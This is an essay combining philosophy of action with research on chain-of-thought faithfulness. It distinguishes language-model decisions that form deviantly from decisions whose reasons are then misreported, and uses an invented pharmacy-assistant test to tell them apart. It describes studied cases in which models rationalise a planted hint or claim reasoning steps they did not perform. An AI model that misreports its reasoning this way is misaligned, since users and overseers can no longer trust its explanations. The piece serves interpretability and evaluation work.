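# Deviantly Formed Decisions and Misreported Reasons in Language Models

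## Decisions, reasons and written reasoning in language models

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them for reasons as well as answers. Two things can go wrong. The considerations inside the model may cause its answer in the wrong way, or the model may reach its answer soundly and then misdescribe how it did so. Researchers often call both failures "unfaithful", so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. Distinguishing them takes some computer science and some philosophy of action, which studies how the things people do differ from the things that merely happen to them.

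### How a model writes its reasoning

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, from the text so far, and uses them to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for each new token. The activations at any point depend only on the text up to that point, so the model has no separate place to keep notes. But the activations can hold a lot of information that a reader could not find in the text, sometimes including the answer to a question before the model has begun to write it.

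A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. Users can get one by asking the model to think step by step, and developers can train models to write one unprompted. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root, 13, and adds the sides to reach 30 cm. The 13 is already in the text the model is working from when it produces "30", so only an easy addition remains. Splitting a problem into steps like this often improves the answer.

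*Position* (2026), a paper about making models' outputs consistent with one another, describes the procedure in symbols, with p for the prompt, c for the chain and a for the answer. The model first samples c from P(c | p), the probability of each possible chain given the prompt, and then samples a from P(a | p, c). Because the answer depends on both p and c, it can draw on the chain, the prompt, or both. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats these as two routes, one from the prompt through the chain to the answer and the other a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer.

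Now suppose the user forbids any working, the model replies "30 cm" at once, and the user then asks how it got there. The model may write out exactly the same steps, but this time they come after the answer and cannot have helped to produce it. Such an explanation can only be a report, though it may well be true. A chain of thought can be both a report and part of the working, which causes much of the confusion about it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues to regard the chain as "externalized computational state", closer to scratch paper than to a message for a reader.

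A chain of thought can come before the answer without having led to the decision. A model may fix its answer internally before it writes the first step, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a pre-committed answer. As an explanation of the decision, the chain is then an after-the-fact account, even though it comes before the printed answer. This need not be visible in the text, and the steps in the triangle example would look the same either way.

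### Having a reason and acting on it

"Decision" and "reason" ordinarily describe people, so they need a less demanding sense when applied to a program. *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It* (2019), a philosophical taxonomy of behaviour, describes making a decision as settling what to do in a situation that was open until then. In functional terms, a model decides when it selects one answer or action over the alternatives, whether or not it is conscious of anything. It may select option B in a multiple-choice test, or take a step with consequences, such as deleting a file instead of asking first. Such steps are possible because developers now build the kind of system that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, in which a language model can act in the world as well as talk about it.

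A reason, in the same thin sense, is a consideration that the model represents, in its activations or its written reasoning, and that counts for or against a decision. For example, the fact that a triangle has a right angle counts in favour of using the Pythagorean theorem. Many causes are not reasons. The random draw that picks a token helps cause the answer, but it does not count in favour of anything. Some philosophers deny that models have reasons or make decisions at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that, on realist views of the mind, it is far from obvious that artificial systems have the internal states that having reasons or making decisions would require. *Against Coercion* (2026), by contrast, argues that current models already show some responsiveness to reasons, since they could not otherwise keep track of what their users want.

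A person can have a reason for an action and do exactly what it favours, while acting for some other reason or for none. The American philosopher Donald Davidson made this point in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, a person's reason for an action pairs a favourable attitude (wanting a tastier stew) with a belief (that adding sage will improve it). The pair shows what favoured the action from the person's own point of view. In Davidson's example, from a later essay in the collection, a cook has this desire and belief but puts in sage thinking it is parsley, or because something joggled his hand. His reason for adding sage does not explain why he added it. Davidson concluded that the word "because" in "he did it because he wanted to" has to stand for a causal connection. The basis of a decision is the reason or reasons for which someone in fact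 decided, and a list of all the good reasons that person had does not reveal it.

The point extends fairly easily to models. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which studies deception by language models, invokes Davidson's distinction and calls for causal evidence that the objective an observer attributes to a system actually organises its behaviour. This requirement does not depend on whether the system is conscious. The paper also raises a harder problem, whether an objective that drives a model's behaviour belongs to the model or only came from the prompt, and reports that none of its experimental designs could settle this. We don't need to solve that problem to identify the basis of a single decision, because a model can decide on the basis of a consideration that came from the prompt.

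Ten years later, in a 1973 paper, Davidson found that causation was not enough. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. His reason for letting go caused him to let go. Yet in Davidson's account it may be that he "never chose to loosen his hold", and he did not do it intentionally.

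So a reason must cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. Adding another mental step does not help, because each causal link can go wrong by itself. Suppose the belief and the want first cause the climber to want to loosen his hold. Davidson wrote that we would still have to ask how they caused that further want, and how the further want caused his hand to open.

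Philosophers have since tried to do better, and *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (Yashin, 2025) classifies their attempts. Some accounts require that there be no gap between the intention and the movement, so that nothing can intervene. Others require the intention to guide the movement throughout. A third group requires sensitivity, meaning that the movement would have been different if the content of the intention had been slightly different. Yashin favours reliability, meaning that the pathway from intention to outcome regularly produces what the agent intended.

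Sensitivity is perhaps the easiest of these to picture. In *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed*, Adams (1989) describes a man whose intention to drop a precious vase makes him shake so badly that he drops it. He would have dropped it even if he had changed his mind. Similarly, if the climber had believed, absurdly, that gripping harder would get rid of the other man, the same horror might still have opened his fingers. The thought opened them because it upset him, regardless of which action it favored.

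Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, thinks Davidson was right to despair of defining "the right way". On his view, there is no natural line between normal and deviant chains, just as there is none between a medicine's main effects and its side effects, which differ only in that somebody wanted the main effects. This is a serious objection to a finished definition, but a much weaker one to the modest project of recognising clear cases, since we can recognise a case like the climber's without such a definition.

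### Where the chain can go wrong

Reasons lead to a decision, the decision leads to a movement, and the movement leads to a result.

The link from movement to result fails in a story that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired as he had decided to, and only the killing was accidental. The link from decision to movement fails in an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, which Shepherd retells in *The Contours of Control*. A philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, but the intention upsets him, and his shaking hand knocks the glass over.

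For language models, the link from reasons to decision matters most. In an ordinary chat, little can go wrong between selecting an answer and printing it. The closest equivalent to a person's trembling hand is the sampling of an improbable token. A model that runs commands on a computer can set off something nobody foresaw, but those are accidents of the environment. A user who reads a model's reasons wants to know whether those considerations led to the choice, and whether they did so because of their relevance to the question.

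In Davidson's story the climber makes no decision, so he is not quite an example of a badly formed one. His reasons loosen his grip without his deciding anything. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's version gives him an intention to loosen his grip, so the fault lies between the decision and the movement.) He would be an example if the thought of the other man's weight made him panic, and in his panic he decided to let go. His reason would then both cause the decision and support it, but he would have panicked when he should have weighed the reason.

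*Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains* (Mele, 1987) describes a case that starts to go wrong equally early. Fred is taking a multiple-choice test and is sure that the answer to one question is "bee", which is option a. His pencil slips and he circles b. Later, copying his circled letters onto the answer sheet, he fills in b, intending to give the right answer, and b happens to be right. The fault occurs before that intention, and everything from the intention onwards runs normally. Mele calls this "tertiary waywardness". The case resembles the altered climber but differs in that Fred's confidence in "bee" was a reason to choose a, so it helped to cause a choice that it did not support.

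Mele takes the term "antecedential waywardness" from Myles Brand and uses it for a faulty connection between mental antecedents and the behaviour that results. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, likewise places antecedential deviance between mental events and bodily movements, while Adams narrows it to the connection between the intention and the movement. None of them uses the term for a fault confined to the formation of the decision, although the word suggests that meaning.

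### What "faithful" means

The other failure concerns the account a model gives of its reasons. The standard term for a good account is "faithful", which predates chain of thought. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) were writing about explanations such as heat maps, which score each word of the input by its supposed importance to the output. They proposed that an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and distinguished this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. In their worst case, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the program reached it.

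An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the map highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions, but the maps would still show nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also opposed having people rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They thought it unproductive to keep proving methods unfaithful by counterexample, since every explanation simplifies and a counterexample can always be found. They proposed asking instead how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

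Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is still in use. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes it in one of the instructions it gives to models, and warns them not to state anything that is not their true reasoning or leave out anything that was causally important for the answer. Other recent work has broadened the meaning of "faithful". *Faithfulness as Information Flow* counts a chain as faithful only if the prompt's influence on the answer passes through it, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg required the chain to describe the model's reasoning accurately. A chain can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, a model might work out the triangle internally by the Pythagorean theorem and then write the theorem down in a chain that the answer never draws on. The chain would describe the reasoning accurately but have no effect on the answer.

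Barez and colleagues require both, and more. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer; the conclusion must depend on the reasoning and not on an undisclosed factor; the account must include every critical cause; and the reasoning must be sound. They grant that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly, yet they list it among conditions that are jointly necessary. The 2020 definition avoids this problem. Under it, a climber who correctly says afterwards that fright loosened his grip has given a faithful explanation, even though the process he describes went badly wrong.

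## A badly formed decision and a false account of it

Unlike the climber, who gives an honest account of a badly formed decision, a person can decide sensibly and afterwards give the wrong reason, out of embarrassment or by mistake. Because each failure can occur alone, each needs its own definition.

Deviant formation occurs when a reason causes the decision it supports, but not through its bearing on that decision. Schlosser's *Bending it Like Beckham* proposes that a bodily movement is an action only if a mental state causes it in virtue of that state's content, and not merely by making the person nervous. This condition rules out cases like the climber's, and it can also apply one step earlier, to the selection of an answer.

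Schlosser applies his condition only at the level of explanation that includes intentions, actions and nervousness, and says that applying it to nerves confuses two levels. Taken literally, the condition would seem to rule out every action, because the events in nerves and muscles between an intention and a raised arm are not about anything and so cannot respond to content. Language models need the same restriction, since the many multiplications and additions between a prompt and the model's choice are not about anything either. We can still ask whether the choice depends on what a consideration means. Because meaning reaches a model only through tokens, this amounts to asking whether the choice follows the meaning of a passage when the wording changes, or a particular word even when the meaning changes.

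A decision can be soundly formed, that is, not deviantly formed, even when the reason for it is bad or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* discusses Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing, but the supposed infidelity moved Othello because he took it to favour killing her, so his decision was not deviantly formed.

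A misreport is an explanation that falsely names a basis or process other than the actual one. An explanation that only leaves out an influence is an omission. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses counterfactual experiments to check models' explanations, makes the same distinction. In one of its examples, what a model knew about "the real Wilson" overrode the user's explicit request, and the written reasoning did not reveal this. The reasoning asserted no wrong cause, but nobody could have predicted the model's action from it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, describes a subtler way to mislead, in which a valid-sounding argument overemphasizes the considerations on one side and downplays those on the other.

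Suppose a user asks a model whether to go on a mountain walk. The forecast mentions afternoon thunderstorms, and the model advises against going.

| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound formation** | The model weighs the danger of lightning on an exposed ridge, and says that this decided the matter. | The model weighs the danger of lightning, but says that it decided on the length of the route, which made no difference. |
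| **Deviant formation** | The word "thunderstorms" sets off a stock warning, which would have appeared even if the forecast had ruled storms out. The model says that the word triggered its advice. | The word sets off the same stock warning, and the model says that it weighed the danger of lightning. |

People truthfully report deviant decisions whenever they say that they panicked, so such reports are less far-fetched than they may look. A greater worry for users is that a model that weighed the lightning and a model that reacted to a word could explain their decisions in identical sentences, though the explanation would be true of only one of them.

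### When a cue decides

Now suppose the user ends the question with "I expect you'll say no", and this remark alone, not the storms or the ridge, makes the model say no. The user's expectation is a cue that doesn't count against the walk. None of the model's reasons caused the decision, so none could have caused it in the wrong way.

Following a cue differs from deviant formation, though the two are easy to confuse because in both cases something other than the weighing of reasons produced the decision. In deviant formation, a relevant consideration was active and the model responded to it badly, whereas a model that follows a cue may have had no relevant consideration at all. The cue case also resembles a misreport, because a model that has followed a cue often then writes a respectable argument about lightning. Researchers look for such arguments when they plant cues in questions. The argument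 is a failure in addition to the bad decision, since if the model had written "you seemed to expect a no", its report would have been true but its advice would have been no better.

Some cues are also reasons. If the user had mentioned that a mountain guide advised against the walk, that would be a reason not to go, and a model could properly base its advice on it. The guide's opinion would be the basis for the advice if the model used it as evidence, but not if the model just went along with it.

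### What "because" leaves open

Explanations of decisions often use the word "because", which can introduce either a cause or a basis. Neta (2015), in *Basing is Conjuring*, distinguishes a reason why someone believes or does something, which is anything that explains it, from a reason for which they believe or do it. In his example, So-Hyun sees a hairless dog while her friend Adede points at it and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun has good evidence that Adede is trustworthy about dogs, but she does not trust her. The remark catches So-Hyun's attention and reminds her what Chinese Cresteds look like, and she comes to believe that the dog is one based on that memory.

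Adede's remark is a good reason to believe that the dog is a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun heard the remark and it helped to cause her belief, but it is not the reason for which she holds that belief. Neta concludes that every reason for which someone believes something is also a reason why they believe it, but not the other way round. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, jealousy explains why Othello kills Desdemona, but it is not what he takes to favour killing her. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) likewise allows that a reason can cause a belief that is not based on it.

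Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* gives an example where the ambiguity could cause real trouble. Diana drafts a scathing reply to an irritating email. She does not intend to send it, but her cursor is hovering over "Send". She thinks how good it would feel to send it, and the thought excites her so much that her finger trembles and clicks. If Diana later says "it went because I thought how good it would feel", she is right about the cause, but colleagues who take this to be her reason for sending it are wrong, because she never decided to send it.

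When a model says "I did it because of R" about a deviantly formed decision, the sentence is half true. R helped cause the decision but was not its basis, and most listeners will take the sentence to give the basis. The sentence is a misreport if the model presents R as the basis. If the model presents R only as a cause, the sentence is true but omits the basis, which a listener would most want to know.

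A model that explains a deviant decision in the ordinary way will therefore almost always misreport it. To avoid this, it would have to describe the trigger. Asking the model whether R was involved doesn't help, because the honest answer is yes whether the decision was sound or deviant.

### Telling the failures apart

We may be able to infer a model's reasons from what it does, without relying on what it says. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) says, roughly, that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. An observer can therefore test for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. The paper proves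 that this behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's beliefs and goals, provided that the agent always chooses optimally, whatever the observer changes, and switches to another action only if that action is strictly better.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance on its way. That is a reasonable reading, but this one comparison can't rule out that the word "ambulance" alone changed the reply. Testing a message that says no ambulance can come would help to settle this.

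Deviance is hard for this kind of account to handle. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets nervous and loses control of the car. He runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They explain that Louis did not intend this death because he did not know who the pedestrian was. But if he had lost control from the shock of recognising his uncle, his beliefs would have been correct and the death would still have been an accident.

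Better-chosen edits can do more. The following example and its numbers are invented. A pharmacy uses a language model as an assistant. An 81-year-old patient asks for an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The assistant reads her file and refuses, writing that she takes warfarin, which interacts with the drug. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the combination can cause serious bleeding. Her age is another reason to avoid the painkiller, since older people are more prone to bleeding.

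Three versions of this assistant could write the same sentence. The sound version refuses because of the interaction, so its sentence is true. In the deviant version, the word "warfarin" in the assistant's own reasoning triggers the refusal, regardless of the meaning of the sentence it appears in. The misreporting version refuses because of the patient's age, which is a good reason, but cites warfarin instead.

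Testers run each version 100 times on the original case and 100 times after each of four edits. For the edits to the warfarin note, they change the assistant's sentence and the patient's file together:

- They delete every mention of warfarin.
- They reverse the meaning but keep the word, so that both texts say she does not take warfarin.
- They keep the meaning but drop the word, so that both say she takes Coumadin, a brand name for warfarin.
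- They leave the warfarin note as it was and lower her age from 81 to 41.

| Refusals per 100 runs (invented) | Original | Warfarin note removed | Meaning reversed, word kept | Meaning kept, word gone | Age lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and truly reported | 96 | 7 | 8 | 94 | 95 |
| Deviant, set off by the word | 96 | 10 | 95 | 12 | 96 |
| Sound but misreported, resting on age | 96 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 6 |

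Small differences here could be due to chance, because the assistant samples its words at random. A refusal rate of 95% over 100 runs has a standard error of about 2 percentage points (the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 100). The gap between 7 and 10 could also be due to chance.

The obvious test is to remove the note, and the deviant version passes it. Its refusals fall by 86, compared with 89 for the sound version, so a tester who used only this test would conclude that warfarin was the basis for refusing in both. The test does identify the misreporting version, whose refusals hardly change.

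Reversing the meaning exposes the deviant version, which still refuses 95 times in 100 after reading that the patient does not take warfarin. The misreporting version also refuses 95 times, so from this result alone a tester would know that the assistant's stated reason was not its basis for refusing, but not whether the word had triggered the refusal or had no effect.

The two tests together separate all three versions. After removal, the sound version refuses 7 times, the deviant version 10 times, and the misreporting version 95 times. After reversal, the counts are 8, 95, and 95. Lowering the age shows what the misreporting version was relying on. Replacing "warfarin" with "Coumadin", another name for the same drug, confirms the diagnosis of the deviant version. It also shows why the flaw matters, because in 88 of 100 runs the deviant version now gives the painkiller to a patient who is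 on warfarin.

The testers change both the file and the sentence because the assistant might have a pre-committed answer, the subject of *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. Suppose the sound version decides to refuse while reading the file, before writing its sentence. If testers changed only the sentence, refusals would stay near 96, and a true explanation would look false. If they changed only the file, the word would remain in the assistant's reasoning, and the deviant version would keep reacting to it.

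Real cases will be messier. If warfarin and age were each enough for a refusal, removing only one would change nothing, and a true statement that warfarin was a reason would look like a misreport until someone removed both. None of the four edits would make much difference either if the assistant refused only because of a cue, such as the pharmacist typing "another refusal, I suppose". To find that cause, the testers would have to think of deleting the remark.

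The edits also do not test everything that the definition of deviant formation requires. An assistant might correctly process the note that the patient takes warfarin, but refuse her every drug, including those that do not interact with warfarin. It would pass removal, reversal and rewording because it responds to the note's meaning, even though it does not respond to how the note bears on the particular request. To detect this, the testers would have to keep the note the same and change the drug.

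Neta calls the corresponding kind of evidence in human reasoning "side defeat". It casts doubt on whether a person's reason supports the conclusion, without counting against the reason itself or directly against the conclusion. So-Hyun, for example, should become less confident if she learns that this particular dog is very unusual for its breed. An assistant that refuses on the basis of an interaction should be open to the same sort of correction.

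### How researchers merge the failures

Research on chains of thought often gives these failures one label. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, uses "unfaithfulness" both for chains that come after a decision instead of causing it and for chains that hide a cue. But, as the triangle example showed, a chain that had no effect on the decision can still describe it correctly.

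*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) divides unfaithful chains of thought into two types. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer that the model has already settled on. In spurious chains, the steps are locally coherent but may lose their causal connection with the question or the answer. The paper compares the written steps with the model's internal computation. Post-hoc reasoning correlates more with mismatches in the content of the steps (0.58) than in how they connect (0.22), while spurious chains correlate more with mismatches in how the steps connect (0.61) than in their content (0.24). This division is useful, but it doesn't separate badly formed decisions from false accounts of them. The deviant pharmacy assistant fits neither type, because it had not settled on an answer beforehand and its warfarin sentence has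 a very strong causal connection with the refusal.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates the question of whether a model needs its chain from the question of whether a chain that contains an error constrains what the model writes next. Both questions concern the process, and a chain could do well on both and still misdescribe how the model reached its decision.

The fullest set of criteria comes from Barez and colleagues, whose four conditions for a faithful chain are causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Relevance and dependence concern the process, since they are about what the written steps do. Completeness concerns the report. Soundness concerns the quality of the reasoning, by standards such as logic or law, and so differs from sound formation. (Othello's reasoning might fail it.) Here is how the three pharmacy assistants would fare:

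| Condition | Property of | Sound version | Deviant version | Misreporting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance: negating the step changes the answer | Process | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Causal dependence: the answer depends on the stated reasoning (checked by removing it) | Process | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Completeness: the account includes every critical cause | Report | Passes | Fails | Fails |
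| Soundness: the written argument is a good one | Reasoning | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Causal relevance is in effect the reversal test, and causal dependence is the removal test if it is checked by deleting the stated reason. The conditions are therefore enough to tell the three assistants apart. But Barez and colleagues require all four conditions for faithfulness, so the deviant assistant and the misreporting assistant both count only as unfaithful.

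The July 2025 version of the paper merged the failures even further. Barez and colleagues called an explanation faithful if it was both procedurally correct and an accurate reflection of the model's decision process, so an honest account of bad reasoning could not qualify. The 2026 version drops correctness from this summary and counts an explanation as faithful if it names everything that mattered causally and correctly describes how those factors together produced the decision. This is an improvement because it makes clear what is wrong with the deviant assistant's sentence, which names an important factor but gives the wrong idea of how that factor led to the refusal. However, the 2026 version still lists soundness as a necessary condition.

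Barez and colleagues also describe a looser standard, the "causal" chain, whose written steps correspond to activations that measurably affect later steps and the final answer. They rightly recommend it over chains with steps that have no effect, but the deviant assistant would easily meet it, since its warfarin sentence changes the outcome in most runs.

Barez and colleagues list three failure modes, one of which is bias-driven rationalisation. In this mode, something in the prompt sways the model's answer, and its chain of thought justifies the answer on other grounds. They call such chains actively misleading. In their example, a trigonometry problem came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model invented arithmetic that led to 4, and an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. In the terms used here, a cue determined the decision, and the model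 then misreported its reasons. If the model took the hint as good evidence, however, the hint was the basis for its decision, and only the report was at fault.

In silent error correction, a model writes that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16, then adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. The table lists this as a breach of soundness, among other conditions. The written reasoning is unsound, but the computation that produced the answer may have been fine, with the error confined to a line the model did not use. A person can similarly write down the wrong number and carry on with the correct one in mind.

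The last entry, latent shortcuts, covers answers that come wholly or partly from a process the chain does not mention, such as a memorised pattern. The table describes these chains as "lossy, not false", which would make them omissions. But in one of the paper's own examples, a model added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup and then claimed to have carried digits, which is a misreport.

The table has no row for deviant formation, in which a relevant reason appears in the chain and causes the decision it supports, but in the wrong way. This omission matters to anyone fixing a model. If the pharmacy assistant's developers learned only that it was unfaithful, they would not know whether to work on how it handles the word "warfarin" or on how it explains itself.

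Many papers depend on chains of thought being faithful in some sense. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify them. They told GPT-4o to ask which of a paper's claims would become false if chains were proven not to reflect the model's computation. By this measure, 21.7% of the papers had central claims that depended on chains of thought. In 18.6%, the method relied on them, for instance to diagnose a model's errors, and in 3.1%, a claim about safety or deployment relied on them. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37), though these samples are small.

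The overall figure is probably too high. Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o had counted 10 of these papers as relying on chains when the researchers had not. If GPT-4o flagged about 22 of the 100, the same rate as in the full set, nearly half of those flags were doubtful, and the true share could be nearer 12% unless GPT-4o also missed some. Most of the disagreements concerned papers that use chains inside a method, for example as a reward signal in training, without claiming that the chains explain anything. Unfaithful chains might still be a problem for those papers.

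Which failure would hurt someone depends on how they use a model's chains of thought. Someone who reads the chains to diagnose the model's errors needs them to be true, while someone who trains a model by rewarding individual steps needs those steps to affect the answer in the right way. The question that Barez and colleagues gave GPT-4o covers both kinds of reliance.

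## Can the basis of a decision be separated from the agent's account of it?

Calling an explanation a misreport assumes that the decision already had a basis, which the explanation did not create. The pharmacy example stipulated this. Epistemologists have long argued over whether such a basis exists. They ask what it is to believe something for a reason, and call the link between the belief and the reason the "basing relation". Most of the debate concerns belief, but Neta, in *The Basing Relation* (2019), counts deciding and intending among the things people do for reasons in this sense. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, also assumes that one account will cover believing and acting.

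### Causes that are not bases

According to causal theories, which dominate the field, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason produces or sustains the belief. Turri argues for this from the idea that reasons make a difference. He imagines Butch, a master butcher who can judge the weight of a slab of meat by eye to within a pound. Butch sees a slab on a scale that reads 25 pounds, so his own estimate and the scale each give him an excellent reason to believe that it weighs that much, but he believes it for only one of these reasons. Something must explain which one, and Turri thinks that no rival to causation has explained it. On this view, Butch could give a customer either reason without changing which one had convinced him.

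As with Davidson's climber, though, causation is not enough for basing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* illustrates the problem with a case from Alvin Plantinga. Plantinga suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him, he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it is not his evidence that his leg hurts. If a friend asks why he thinks his leg hurts, Plantinga can truthfully answer that he feels it, and add that seeing Sylvia led to the accident.

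Seeing Sylvia is not evidence of a sore leg, so the case is not quite one of deviant formation, which requires a reason that supports what it causes. *Believing for Reasons* (Jewell 2015) gives a case that meets this requirement. Someone hears thunder, gets nervous, trips, and as a result happens to look up and see lightning. The thunder is a good reason to believe that there is lightning, and it caused that belief, but the person holds the belief on the basis of seeing the flash.

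### What the causal theories suggest testing

Kevin McCain tries to exclude such cases with the idea of an intervention, a change to one factor while the others stay fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a belief is based on a set of reasons if each of them actually and directly causes it, and together they would still sustain it if all its other direct causes were removed. Seeing Sylvia affects the belief about the leg only through the pain, so the pain alone is the basis.

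For a model, this suggests a test that keeps the stated reason and deletes everything else that might be producing the decision. Unlike the removal test, it would work even if the patient's warfarin and her age were each enough for the model to refuse.

The directness requirement is harder to apply. Ru Ye argues in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* that it is too strong. Someone who infers "p and q" from "p and q and r", and then infers p, surely believes p on the basis of "p and q and r". McCain replies that the last belief in such a series depends on the first but is not based on it. That reply is awkward for a model that writes out its working. In the triangle problem, the right angle would not be part of the basis for "30 cm", because only an addition remains when the model writes the answer.

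Requiring a reason to cause a belief directly also admits cases in which the belief is not based on the reason. Turri imagines Wilt, who believes that his lettuce has wilted. Through a random malfunction in his brain, this belief directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. Turri concludes that a reason's causing a belief must manifest a cognitive trait. A cognitive trait, in his sense, is a disposition or habit of forming beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting what people say. He takes "manifest" as a basic notion and explains it by example. A microwave oven manifests its power to boil water when it boils a cup of water by heating it, but not when its faulty wiring catches fire and the fire boils the water.

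This suggests testing a model by putting the same kind of consideration into many new cases and looking for a stable pattern, since a single changed answer might be a fluke like Wilt's. Turri's account does not require a mind. He sketches how it could extend to any system with stable features that let it produce a certain kind of result. His example is a coffee machine that catches fire and, by luck, makes a perfect pot.

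But a bad habit is still a habit. Turri counts fallacious patterns of inference among our cognitive traits, and an assistant's refusal whenever it meets the word "warfarin" is also a regular pattern. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of this literature, raises a similar problem. A woman might have a settled disposition to let some consideration sustain one of her beliefs, even though she thinks the two are unconnected. It is hard to accept that the consideration is her reason for the belief.

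The survey tries to solve this by requiring that the agent treat the consideration as a reason, which she could do without having the concept of a reason. Jewell instead requires a capacity whose function is to be sensitive to good reasons. For a model, both proposals still require checking whether the decision depends on what the consideration means and whether it is relevant. Repetition must therefore be combined with the reversal test.

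None of these tests uses the agent's own account, and inferring the basis from that account is risky. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model choose and explain settings for two technical tasks. In compiler optimisation, which makes programs run faster, about 72% of its actions succeeded, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. In tuning the training of a neural network, 90% of its explanations matched, but only 60% of its actions succeeded. Chacón Sartori concludes that models' outputs systematically lack a proper basing relation.

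A decision can be based on a reason even if the reason is mistaken or the action fails. In one compiler case, the model recommended vectorisation, a way of processing several numbers at once, saying this would make better use of fast memory. The program did speed up, but for a different reason. The model may still have chosen vectorisation because it expected this benefit, just as Othello acted on a false belief. In one of the training cases, the model correctly diagnosed instability and picked a standard remedy, which failed. The diagnosis may well have been its basis for picking that remedy. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the diagnosis and see whether the action changed.

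### The superstitious lawyer

Keith Lehrer denied that a basis has to be a cause. In his example, retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia, a lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence points to the client's guilt in the first seven, and everyone believes he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he comes to believe the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the cards were right.

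The lawyer sees that the reasoning is good. But the crimes are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and the reasoning alone could never overcome this wish. He keeps his belief only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought the reasoning still gives the lawyer knowledge. If Lehrer is right, and knowledge requires a belief based on good reasons, then the lawyer's belief is based on reasoning that does not cause it.

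Alvin Goldman was not persuaded. He wrote that if he clearly imagined that the lawyer believed solely because of the cards, "it seems intuitively wrong to say that he knows". *Epistemic Reasons II* adds that the example works only if the evidence makes no difference to the belief, even as partial support, and that once this is clear, the claim to knowledge looks doubtful. Turri agrees with Goldman but admits he has found no plausible way to argue the point without begging the question.

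Whatever we call the cards, the lawyer would change his mind if they changed, but not if someone found a flaw in his reasoning. Anyone who wants to predict what he will believe next therefore needs to know about the cards. It seems clearer to call them his basis, and to call the reasoning a justification he also has. If Lehrer were right, many apparent misreports by models would need another look, because a model might follow a cue, then write a sound argument for the same answer, and that argument could count as its basis.

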